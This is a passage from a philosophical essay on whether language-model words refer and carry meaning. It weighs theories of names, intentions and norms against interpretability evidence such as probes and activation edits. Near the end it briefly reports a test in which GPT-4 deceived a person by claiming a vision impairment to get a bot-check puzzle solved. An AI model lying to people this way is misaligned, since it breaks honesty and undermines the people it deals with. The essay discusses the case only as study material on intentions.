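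A model trained on the same article could produce the same false sentence. Like Luke, it would have no experience of Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that describing training data as mere form is misleading. The strings have histories of use, and those histories may determine what a model's words refer to even if the model has no access to them. Bender and Koller argued that a model cannot learn how words relate to things. Mandelkern and Linzen reply to a slightly different claim, since a model's word could refer to a thing without the model having learned that it does.

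This argument does not depend on a model's activations. Finding Peano's dates inside a model would not show that its word "Peano" refers to him, just as Luke's ignorance about Peano does not show that Luke's word fails to refer to him.

Mandelkern and Linzen see whether a model belongs to the speech community as the central issue, and they leave it open. Membership may require an implicit intention to use words as the community does, which even a small child can have without being able to explain it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the appeal to deference because they think models lack the intentions that meaning requires.

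British and American writers use "chips" for different foods. Suppose researchers found a state inside the model that tracks where a writer comes from, and that editing it changed whether the model wrote about chips as hot food or as a snack from a packet. The model would be adjusting its use of the word to a particular community, though this might still fall short of an intention.

### Inheriting a name

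Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, develops the externalist argument in more detail. He contrasts it with the older description theory, which says that a name refers to whatever uniquely fits the information competent speakers associate with it. That theory would make it hard for models to refer to Obama, because they would need to know things about him and also know which of them belong to the meaning of his name. But Koch thinks the theory is wrong about people. He imagines Martha, who has never heard of Obama until a conspiracy theorist tells her that Barack Obama was not born in the United States. When she repeats this or asks who Obama is, she is talking about Obama, even though the only thing she has heard about him is false.

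In the philosopher Saul Kripke's alternative account, someone first names a thing by pointing to it or describing it, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. To join the chain, a new speaker has to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give that name to a pet aardvark doesn't have this intention.

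Koch makes his task harder by assuming that models have no mental states and therefore no intentions. He asks whether joining a chain requires an intention to conform or only the absence of a conflicting intention like the aardvark owner's. A system with no intentions meets the weaker requirement. A random letter generator meets it too, but if it produced "Obama", the word would not derive from anyone's use of the name, whereas a model's "Obama" does. Koch concludes that the names and many of the general terms in a model's output refer to the same things as ours.

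Other philosophers also find a source of reference outside the model, in accounts that need no evidence from activations. Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, argues against looking for that source in the model's intentions. In a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, she distinguishes the meaning that speakers give their words through beliefs and intentions from the meaning that words have in a language regardless of who uses them. In her view, human speech has both kinds, while a model's output has only the second. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication and appeals instead to the intentions of the model's designers.

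Inheritance does not explain what every word refers to. The referents of "I" and "here" change with the speaker and the place. Earlier uses of "I" referred to the people who wrote them, so a chatbot's "I" can't simply inherit its referent.

A name can also have several histories. Suppose a model writes "Paris has about 25,000 inhabitants", which is roughly true of Paris, Texas, but false of Paris, France. Both places appear in the training text, so the history of the word does not settle which one the sentence is about. If the surrounding text doesn't settle it either, activations might. Researchers could check whether the model had a state specific to the Texan town, and whether replacing it with the state for the French capital changed the number to about two million. Someone who accepts Koch's account could use the results to decide which history this use of the name belongs to, and so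 whether the sentence is true.

### A name with no history

Lederman and Mahowald use newly invented names to test the idea that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. On this view, a model passes on what people have written, and its words refer only because those people's words did.

This view can account for new sentences. A simple program that swaps names could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful. A program that drew single words at random might produce the same string by chance, but Lederman and Mahowald deny that the string as a whole would mean anything in that case. They think language models are more like the name-swapping program, because models reliably preserve the intelligibility of their training text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

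Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them without revealing who they were. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet for the rights of the third estate, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him that before, so the model could not have inherited the name's reference.

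Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might still supply the referent, and raise a difficulty for each.

- **Raters.** Models that have had no human feedback can probably do the task well enough too.
- **Designers.** One team might build a model to measure the probability of sentences, and another might build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's new names referred to anything.
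- **Users.** A random process could generate the same prompt by chance, and the invented name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- **Readers.** People can make just as much sense of words that the wind has written in sand, which mean nothing.

Lederman and Mahowald consider readers the most promising of the four. But a simpler explanation is that the model itself intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They argue that anyone who gives this theory some credence should count new names as evidence that models have intentions. This evidence is behavioural, but they allow that the case also supports a more generic kind of representational state, the kind interpretability researchers look for.

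Activations could help show whether the name referred to anyone. The execution fits Robespierre, but the pamphlet sounds more like *What Is the Third Estate?* by the Abbé Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. GPT-4 may have been describing Robespierre from the start and got a detail wrong. Or it may have been describing nobody and written one plausible detail after another, in which case the pamphlet is not a mistake about any particular person.

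Researchers with access to a model's activations could look for a state specific to Robespierre when the model first writes the invented name, before it gives any facts. They could then replace that state with the one for Danton, another leader of the Revolution. If the model kept using the name but gave Danton's birthplace and date of death, the state would play much of the role that a decision to name someone plays in a person. Internal evidence could then support the claim that the name refers, which inheritance cannot do because an invented name has no earlier use to inherit from.

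The result would still depend on inheritance in another way, because an internal state can tie "Marion Starlight" to Robespierre only if the state is already about him, and that connection comes from texts that use his real name. The experiment would therefore reveal a new link, inside the model, in a chain of reference that people began.

Lederman and Mahowald's other example has no such chain. A model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names parts of it and uses the names to describe it. Researchers could swap the internal states for two parts and see whether the descriptions swapped too, which would be good evidence about which part each name goes with. But the parts are arrangements of characters in the model's own context, so Bender and Koller could accept that a model refers to text it has just produced and still deny that it refers to coconuts.

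### Features as referential profiles

Rhee gives internal findings a larger role. He accepts that history can connect a model's word to Paris, but thinks this does not explain how the model uses the word appropriately. He proposes that reference depends on a "referential profile", an organised set of ways to use a word, distinguish what it refers to from other things, accept corrections and continue a conversation. People build these profiles partly through perception and memory, whereas models could acquire them only from text.

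Rhee's main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude. The model receives the bridge's name as several tokens, yet the feature responds to the name as a whole, and strengthening it changes what the model writes. He calls it an "internal handle" for an entity. He also cites research on "knowledge neurons" in BERT, which help the model express particular facts. Different wordings can draw out the same fact, for example that Paris is the capital of France, so he argues that the model is not just responding to a fixed string. He does not think that a single neuron stores a whole fact.

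Rhee writes at one point that such findings give "strong reason" to say that models have their own kind of reference. His weaker wording elsewhere is better supported. There he calls the evidence indirect and adds "if it exists" when he mentions this kind of reference.

A model's features need not reflect whether a word refers to anything. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had predicted from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. He later used irregularities in Mercury's orbit to predict another planet, Vulcan, which an amateur astronomer reported seeing but which does not exist. A model trained only on astronomy books from the 1860s could have a feature for each planet. Both features could respond to several descriptions of their planet and change the output when researchers edited them, even though only "Neptune" would refer to a planet.

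Rhee, like Lederman and Mahowald, describes a kind of reference as derivative, meaning that it depends on people's earlier use of language. A photocopied name "Shakespeare" has derivative reference even though the photocopier has no profile of Shakespeare. Features are therefore not necessary for derivative reference, and the Vulcan case suggests that they are not sufficient either.

The steering experiment is also a poor test of a referential profile. Strengthening the feature made Claude describe itself as the bridge, but a profile is supposed to help a speaker distinguish the bridge from other things. Even so, Rhee is right that a history of use does not explain how a model distinguishes Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. Features may well help explain this. They are evidence of how a model uses names competently, and much weaker evidence that the names refer.

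### Reference without a way to catch mistakes

A model whose words refer may still be unable to discover that its own statement is false. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory might write it after using a calibrated instrument, while a text-only model might write it because such figures are typical of laboratory reports. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but only the laboratory has a way to find out if it is wrong.

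Reynolds calls this ability corrective control. It belongs to the whole arrangement that produces an answer, including any search tools, sensors or human reviewers as well as the model. He lists five requirements:

1. Information about the subject reaches the arrangement.
2. The arrangement can register a mismatch between this information and its answer.
3. The check does not simply repeat the error that produced the answer.
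4. The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
5. The arrangement can improve the answer in time.

A thermometer with a separate, well-calibrated monitor could meet the first four requirements. If everyone ignores the monitor's alerts, it fails the fifth.

Training text can reflect past corrections, as when a textbook replaces an old measurement with a better one. A model can inherit these corrections, but an error that arises after training can't affect its output unless something new connects the two. A search tool can make that connection, and so can running a program the model has written and reporting its failure to the model. A user's correction can too, though in an ordinary chat its effect lasts only for that conversation.

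Mandelkern and Linzen end their paper with the case of Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen. They think his words can refer to the outside world. Reynolds does not dispute this, but notes that only what appears on the screen can correct Izzy's mistakes. Bender and Koller's octopus is in the same position, but they reach the opposite conclusion about its words. Pepp suggests that a model may come into contact with objects through whatever shaped its users' messages. Reynolds replies that the users did the perceiving, and that the model has no way to detect from the exchange when a user was wrong.

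In Williams's story, Poland's capital moves to Kraków. Afterwards, the model might still have an internal state about Poland's capital, and its word "Warsaw" might still refer to Warsaw, but neither would help it discover that its answer was out of date. Adding a truth probe would not help either. The probe would fail Reynolds's third requirement because it reads activations that the same outdated training produced and would probably mark the old answer as true.

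None of this counts against reference. Luke still refers to Peano even if he never finds out who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. But this does mean that evidence that a model's words have content or refer is not evidence that the model can keep its answers accurate.

### How much each theory needs the findings

| What fixes a word's reference | Internal findings | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its history in a speech community (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Mostly irrelevant | They could help if membership requires an implicit intention |
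| An inherited chain of use (Koch) | Sometimes helpful | They could show which of several things with the same name a word concerns |
| The language itself (Pepp) | Irrelevant | The word has its meaning whoever uses it |
| The designers' intentions (Wheeler) | Irrelevant | The intentions belong to people |
| Information that speakers associate with the word (the description theory) | Helpful | They could show what information the model has |
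| The model's own intention, for a new name (Lederman and Mahowald) | Helpful | They could show whether the model had settled on a referent |
| A referential profile (Rhee) | Needed | They show whether the model has an internal profile |
| The content of an internal state that the word expresses | Needed | Without such a state, the word would have nothing to express |

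## Why theories based on intentions and norms set the findings aside

Many philosophers think that meaning comes from what a speaker is trying to do, or from the rules and commitments that govern what people say. Someone who holds either view can accept every finding about how models internally represent boards, colours and maps, and still deny that a model means anything by its words. Some go further and deny that the words themselves have any meaning.

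### Intending to be understood

The view based on intentions goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who asked in 1957 how meaning something differs from merely getting someone to believe it. Suppose a woman secretly leaves her neighbour's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect the neighbour. Even if the trick works, she has not meant anything by leaving it there. She would mean something if she told the detective "My neighbour did it" because, according to Grice, she would then intend the detective to recognise what she was trying to get across and to believe it partly for that reason.

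Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intentions. On that definition, an internal map is the wrong kind of evidence of meaning. People can know where Paris is without telling anyone, and a liar can intend to convey that Paris is in Italy without believing it. A state in a model that accurately places Paris in France might therefore be something like knowledge, but it would not be a communicative intention.

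Few people would dispute that speakers mean something only if they have some intention of this sort. Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend a stronger and much more controversial claim, that a sentence has no meaning on a given occasion unless whoever produced it had the right intentions.

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has certain intentions and other attitudes.
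2. Language models lack these attitudes.
3. So their outputs are meaningless.

### "Bat" and "boot"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If that is right, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners' reading made the sentence true.

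Many other expressions leave something open. "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a boy compared with other five-year-olds and false compared with people in general. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman.

These examples show at most that intentions select among the meanings an expression already has. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue for the general claim on the grounds that sounds and marks have no meaning of their own, and that different communities give them different meanings by convention. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but can be about a car in British English, so Sita's intention has to determine which variety she is speaking. But she can't mean anything she likes. In Toronto, she could not use the sentence to talk about a car, because she would have no reason to expect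 Canadians to realise that she was doing so.

The general claim is less convincing than the examples. Something has to determine which conventions apply, but it need not be an intention. If a chatbot has spent ten minutes discussing car repairs with a user in Leeds, the conversation might determine that "boot" means the car's luggage compartment and not footwear.

### What models are supposed to lack

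Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes, because small children too would lack communicative intentions if these had to be explicit thoughts about language. Suppose Sita has two concepts that go with the word "bat", one for the mammal and one for the sports equipment. When she says a sentence with "bat" in it, she counts as implicitly intending to talk about a mammal because a thought containing the mammal concept explains why she says it.

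This definition makes the second premise a claim about internal structure, so interpretability research is directly relevant to it. One of their main arguments is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment. That is true of the embedding but not of the activations in later layers. Suppose the embedding is (1, 1), where the first number represents animals and the second represents sport. After "Out of the cave flew a", the attention step might add (1, 0) from the earlier words, giving (2, 1). After "The cricketer picked up a", it might add (0, 1), giving (1, 2). Later layers can then treat the two uses of the word differently.

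*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) cites evidence from probing that BERT's activations carry information about which expressions refer to the same thing. A model would need this kind of information to tell which expressions refer to Sita, which to Maya and which to the glasses.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that breaking text into tokens destroys information about which units are meaningful. But Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to the whole name, which spans several tokens. Later layers can apparently recover what the tokens don't mark.

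Hattiangadi and Schoubye's boldest claim is that models have no information about what words refer to. Asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, Sita would consult her memories of the two places, but they say a model has no such memories. The probes on Llama-2 count against this as a general claim, since the activation for a place name carries a good deal of information about the place's location. The probes did much worse in New York, which makes it a poor example for the critics to generalize from. But carrying information is not enough for content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that any set of vectors has many possible interpretations, which is Newman's problem again, so a reply would need to draw on what the vectors do or how training produced them.

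They also point to the randomness in how models pick tokens. Sita could word her directions in many ways and still describe the same route, but a model may give inconsistent answers to the same question. Researchers could test how inconsistent the answers are by generating many of them from the same activation. If the wording varied but the route stayed the same, something in the model would have determined the route before the model picked the words.

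The description of tokens and vectors contains nothing that looks like an intention. But the blogger anotherpanacea replies in *Denotation Without Answerability* that a description of neurons firing doesn't either, and people have intentions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also separates beliefs and desires from more demanding states such as consciousness, and urges greater caution only about attributing the demanding ones. The second premise is therefore much less secure than Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest. It still hasn't been refuted, because nobody has shown that a model has a state with both the right content and the right role in producing its words.

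### The boxer and the electrical panel

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also answer philosophers who think meaning does not require such attitudes. On one externalist account, a name refers to the main causal source of the information that a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model has only one vector for the name. If most of the relevant training text concerns a famous boxer, the account implies that a chatbot telling some other Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer.

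This again leaves out activations, which could depend on the customer's details from earlier in the conversation. Their other objection is stronger. Everything has causes, so being caused by something is not enough to represent it.

Conceptual-role theorists' best example is the word "and". Anyone who understands it will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and will infer each of them from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that models do this. But a lamp that lights only when two switches are on follows the same pattern, and its wiring does not mean "and". The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B stand for things that can be true or false. Internal evidence could help here, because if a truth direction does track truth, the model has internal states of roughly the required kind for the sentences joined by "and". What that direction tracks is still disputed.

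Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that people can learn so much from outputs that mean nothing because readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. For example, a chatbot asked whether any mammals can fly might answer that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, there is no fact about what "bat" means in this answer, but people take it to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and useful.

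Researchers could test this claim by replacing the model's activation at "bat" with one from a sentence about cricket and letting the model continue. If it then described willow and handles instead of wings and echolocation, the distinction between the two kinds of bat would exist in the model as well as in its readers. That would make it hard to maintain that only the reader's pretence separates the two readings, though it would not prove that the activation is about bats.

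### Saying what nobody meant

No finding about activations can test the first premise, because it concerns what meaning requires, not what models contain. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, set out three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots produce meaningful language, meaningful language requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that the language is meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald take seriously the possibility that models have intentions. Stone and Stojnić think chatbots probably lack them, but deny that meaningful language requires them.

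Stone and Stojnić conclude that words can have a public meaning that differs from what the speaker had in mind. In one of their examples, Dr. X writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who carries out a medical test at four and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. In another, Dr. X points at Room 9 and says "She should receive her medication in two hours", unaware that the patients have swapped rooms and that his watch has stopped. The nurse gives the wrong patient the medication at the wrong time, but has still done what Dr. X said.

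The misdirected message is not decisive, because Dr. X had an intention when he wrote it. An intention theorist can say that "the test" referred to the child's test and that the nurse made a reasonable mistake. The case of Room 9 is harder to explain away, but the case of Sita's bat supports the opposite conclusion. In all three cases, someone with intentions produced the words, whereas the dispute is about chatbots, which may have none.

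Stone and Stojnić have a second argument that does not depend on slips. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It told her that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had not written. Calling these statements false presupposes that they mean what they normally mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that critics are judging the ersatz meaning. Stone and Stojnić think this way of talking is cumbersome and, if taken far enough, would make the meaning of human speech depend on the interpreter too. These objections weigh against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view but do not refute it.

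Grindrod explains more fully how words could have meaning without an intention behind each use. Even if people need intentions to establish a convention, those who later follow it may not. He develops this idea with two existing theories of language.

The philosopher Gareth Evans held that each name belongs to a practice with shared information about the thing named. Producers deal directly with that thing and can update the information, while consumers rely on what others have contributed. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod suggests that models are consumers of every name they use. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice. Grindrod drops that requirement but keeps the condition that a user must have stored the associated information. His evidence that models have stored it comes mainly from how they use names and answer questions,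 but probes and interventions could also test whether they have.

On Ruth Millikan's theory, a word keeps being used because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and a particular use has its meaning because it continues that history. An ant that traces "bat" in the sand by chance does not continue the word's history. Grindrod argues that a language model does, because it has learned which factors lead people to use the word. A program that only counts pairs of neighbouring words captures too few of those factors. Interpretability research is relevant here too, because it can help show whether a model's word choices depend on the same factors as people's or on something much shallower.

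Ambiguity remains a problem for Grindrod, because "bat" belongs to more than one practice. He mentions a proposal that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can determine which meaning a word had. *Language without communication intention* (Strawson 2018) goes further and argues that a whole community could have a language without any of its members having communication intentions. But Strawson also holds that explaining linguistic meaning requires psychological notions of some kind, so his argument does not show that a system with no psychology could have a language of its own.

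### Reading what a user wants

A July 2026 study, *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), looked inside models for the communicative intentions of users, not those of the models themselves. Kwon wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares a thing they have made and wants either recognition or criticism. The messages in each pair open differently but end identically, for example with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one opening, the person says they are proud of the work, while in the other, they ask for blunt comments.

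Kwon used 60 objects and eight ways of expressing each intention, and always tested the probe on wordings it had not seen. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the probe's accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 100% at layer 24. A classifier that used only the words in the message got 48%, about the same as guessing. The probe also reached 100% on five other models, and 99% on two models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

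In a harder version, the people never said what they wanted. One mentioned that the object was a birthday present for their mother, and another that it was going in a portfolio. Probes identified the likely intention 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the classifier that used only words.

The models did not always act on this information. The table shows how often they replied without feedback when people wanted only recognition, before and after Kwon added a direction for that intention to the models' activations.

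| Model | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Kwon tried 48 random directions of the same size on each of the two smaller Qwen models, and none had as large an effect. But the edit was not very selective. When people had explicitly asked for criticism, it cut the share of replies that gave any from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in the other. Kwon takes this to mean that the represented intention overrode the request. The edit might instead have made the models more inclined to congratulate people, whatever they wanted. As evidence against this explanation, Kwon found that the direction was almost at right angles to one fitted to the replies themselves, but concedes that the second direction was a noisy estimate.

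The results were also weaker for another pair of intentions, wanting someone to listen to a problem and wanting them to solve it. Probe accuracy fell to between 71% and 86%, and random directions changed the replies about as much as the learned direction.

The study is more relevant to understanding, which Bender and Koller define as recovering a speaker's intention, than to speaking. Contrary to what they argued, models trained mainly to predict text seem to recover at least one intention from quite indirect clues. But that intention concerns what sort of reply to send, and replies are part of the text. Even the octopus could learn which messages usually get praise and which get advice. Recovering an intention to talk about coconuts would challenge their argument more seriously.

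Representing an intention is also different from having one. A waiter can see that a customer wants the bill without wanting it himself. The state Kwon found represents what the user wants, whereas a communicative intention would concern what the model itself was trying to get the user to recognise.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, suggests how the gap might narrow. He argues that a model predicts text partly by inferring what the text's author is like, and that the resulting representations can guide the model's output much as an author's intentions guide writing. When a chatbot writes its own reply, the author it represents is the assistant. A novelist can represent a character's intention to deceive without sharing it, but she also has intentions of her own, such as finishing the book. If a model has no intentions beyond those of the assistant it represents, the assistant's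 intentions may be the best candidates for the model's own.

### What an intention would look like inside a model

Behaviour already provides some evidence about models' intentions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes a test in which GPT-4 needed a person to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the person jokingly asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it should make up an excuse, then claimed to have a vision impairment. The people running the test had given GPT-4 its goal. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) similarly argues that the operators of language models usually supply the intent.

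A speaker can have an intention even when the goal came from someone else. A receptionist whose employer tells her to say that the office is closed still intends callers to believe it. A bigger problem is that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its reply.

Stone and Stojnić also argue that training with human feedback rewards particular texts, not the communication of a particular proposition, and so might teach a model to favour words like "yes" whatever they convey. They add that intentions normally involve commitment, since someone who has decided to do something stops considering options that conflict with it. These are reasonable grounds for doubt, but a training objective does not determine how the trained network works, which researchers can examine.

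A case of lying would make the intention easier to isolate. Suppose a model playing a shop assistant knows that the shop closes at six but is instructed to convince a caller that it closes at eight. The time it intends to convey would then differ from the time it believes. Researchers could look for a state that represents the intended closing time and change it to seven. The model should then say seven in English or French, hint at it when a hint is enough, and correct a caller who mishears, while still telling its manager that the shop closes at six. To meet Grice's full definition, the state would also have to depend on whether the caller could recognise what the model was trying to convey. If the caller did not understand English, for example, the model should try another way of getting the message across.

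By their own definition, Hattiangadi and Schoubye should count this as strong evidence of an implicit intention, because a thought would be explaining what the model says. They could still deny that the state is about closing times, but the dispute would then be over theories of content. Someone who thinks intentions require consciousness would not be persuaded.

Intention theorists rely on internal evidence themselves, so it would be odd for them to reject it altogether. Bonard's *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* discusses ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple pattern-matching to turn users' statements into questions. Anyone who learns how ELIZA worked can see that it did not understand its users, though some of them felt that it did. If examining how a system works can show that it lacks communicative intentions, examining a different system could provide evidence that it has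 them.

### Rules and commitments

Other philosophers think that meaning essentially involves norms. To mean something by a word is to be answerable to a standard for using it correctly. Saul Kripke developed an influential argument of this kind from his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", where

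x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

In that case she should have said 5. Everything she has done so far fits both rules. Her dispositions do not determine which rule she is following either, because they include dispositions to make mistakes, and they show only what she will say, not what she ought to say. On Kripke's reading, her answer counts as right or wrong only because she belongs to a community whose members check one another's use of the word.

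The same difficulty arises for the small network that learned to add numbers as on a clock. Suppose it gives an unexpected answer for one pair of numbers. Interpretability researchers might be able to explain exactly how it got that answer, but they could not tell from the mechanism alone whether the network added badly or correctly computed a slightly different function. Theories based on function can reply that training set the standard. A normativist can accept that the network malfunctioned, as a heart does when it skips a beat, and still deny that it broke a rule it was following.

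Robert Brandom describes the relevant norms in terms of commitment and entitlement. Someone who says a scarf is red is committed to its being coloured and not green. Others can ask for her reasons, and if she has none, she loses her entitlement to the claim. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, a practice Brandom calls scorekeeping. He does not deny that people represent things, but he explains what a claim represents by its role in this practice, not the other way round.

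Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies these ideas to language models. He argues that only the human side of a conversation with a model involves norms, for three reasons:

- People alone determine whether an output is correct.
- People alone are accountable for what follows from it.
- The output has no standing in the conversation until someone takes it up.

On this view, a model that gives a wrong answer has not broken a commitment. Fenoglio therefore thinks that a richer internal representation "does not bring the system closer to meaning" but gives people a more elaborate product to interpret. He says the same of experiments in which researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and the model sometimes reports noticing it. Such reports may have the right causes, but nobody can hold the model to them. He adds that no behavioural evidence could satisfy his criterion,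 because the criterion concerns a position in a social practice rather than an ability.

Fenoglio's claim therefore does not depend on any discovery about what models lack. Kripke's argument applies to brains as well as networks, so a complete map of someone's neurons would not show that she meant "plus" either. If the argument works, internal states are not sufficient for meaning in anyone, though they may still be relevant to it.

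Children illustrate why the findings might matter. Parents treat a baby's first words as requests and claims long before the baby can defend them, and they expect more as the child becomes able to remember a promise or give a reason. This treatment gives the child standing as a speaker, but it responds to what the child can do, which depends on what is going on inside the child. A parrot never acquires the same standing, however often the family talks to it.

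Fenoglio leaves open whether artificial systems could occupy such a position under different institutions. Suppose a group of companies let their models negotiate contracts and challenge one another's claims, and took away a model's right to negotiate if it broke an agreement. No probe could establish that these models had made commitments. But the companies would have good reason to ask whether a model kept track of what it had agreed to, and whether a successful challenge changed the model's internal state behind the claim or only the wording of its next reply. Researchers could answer those questions by examining the models' internals, and their findings could influence whether people kept treating the models as answerable for what they said.
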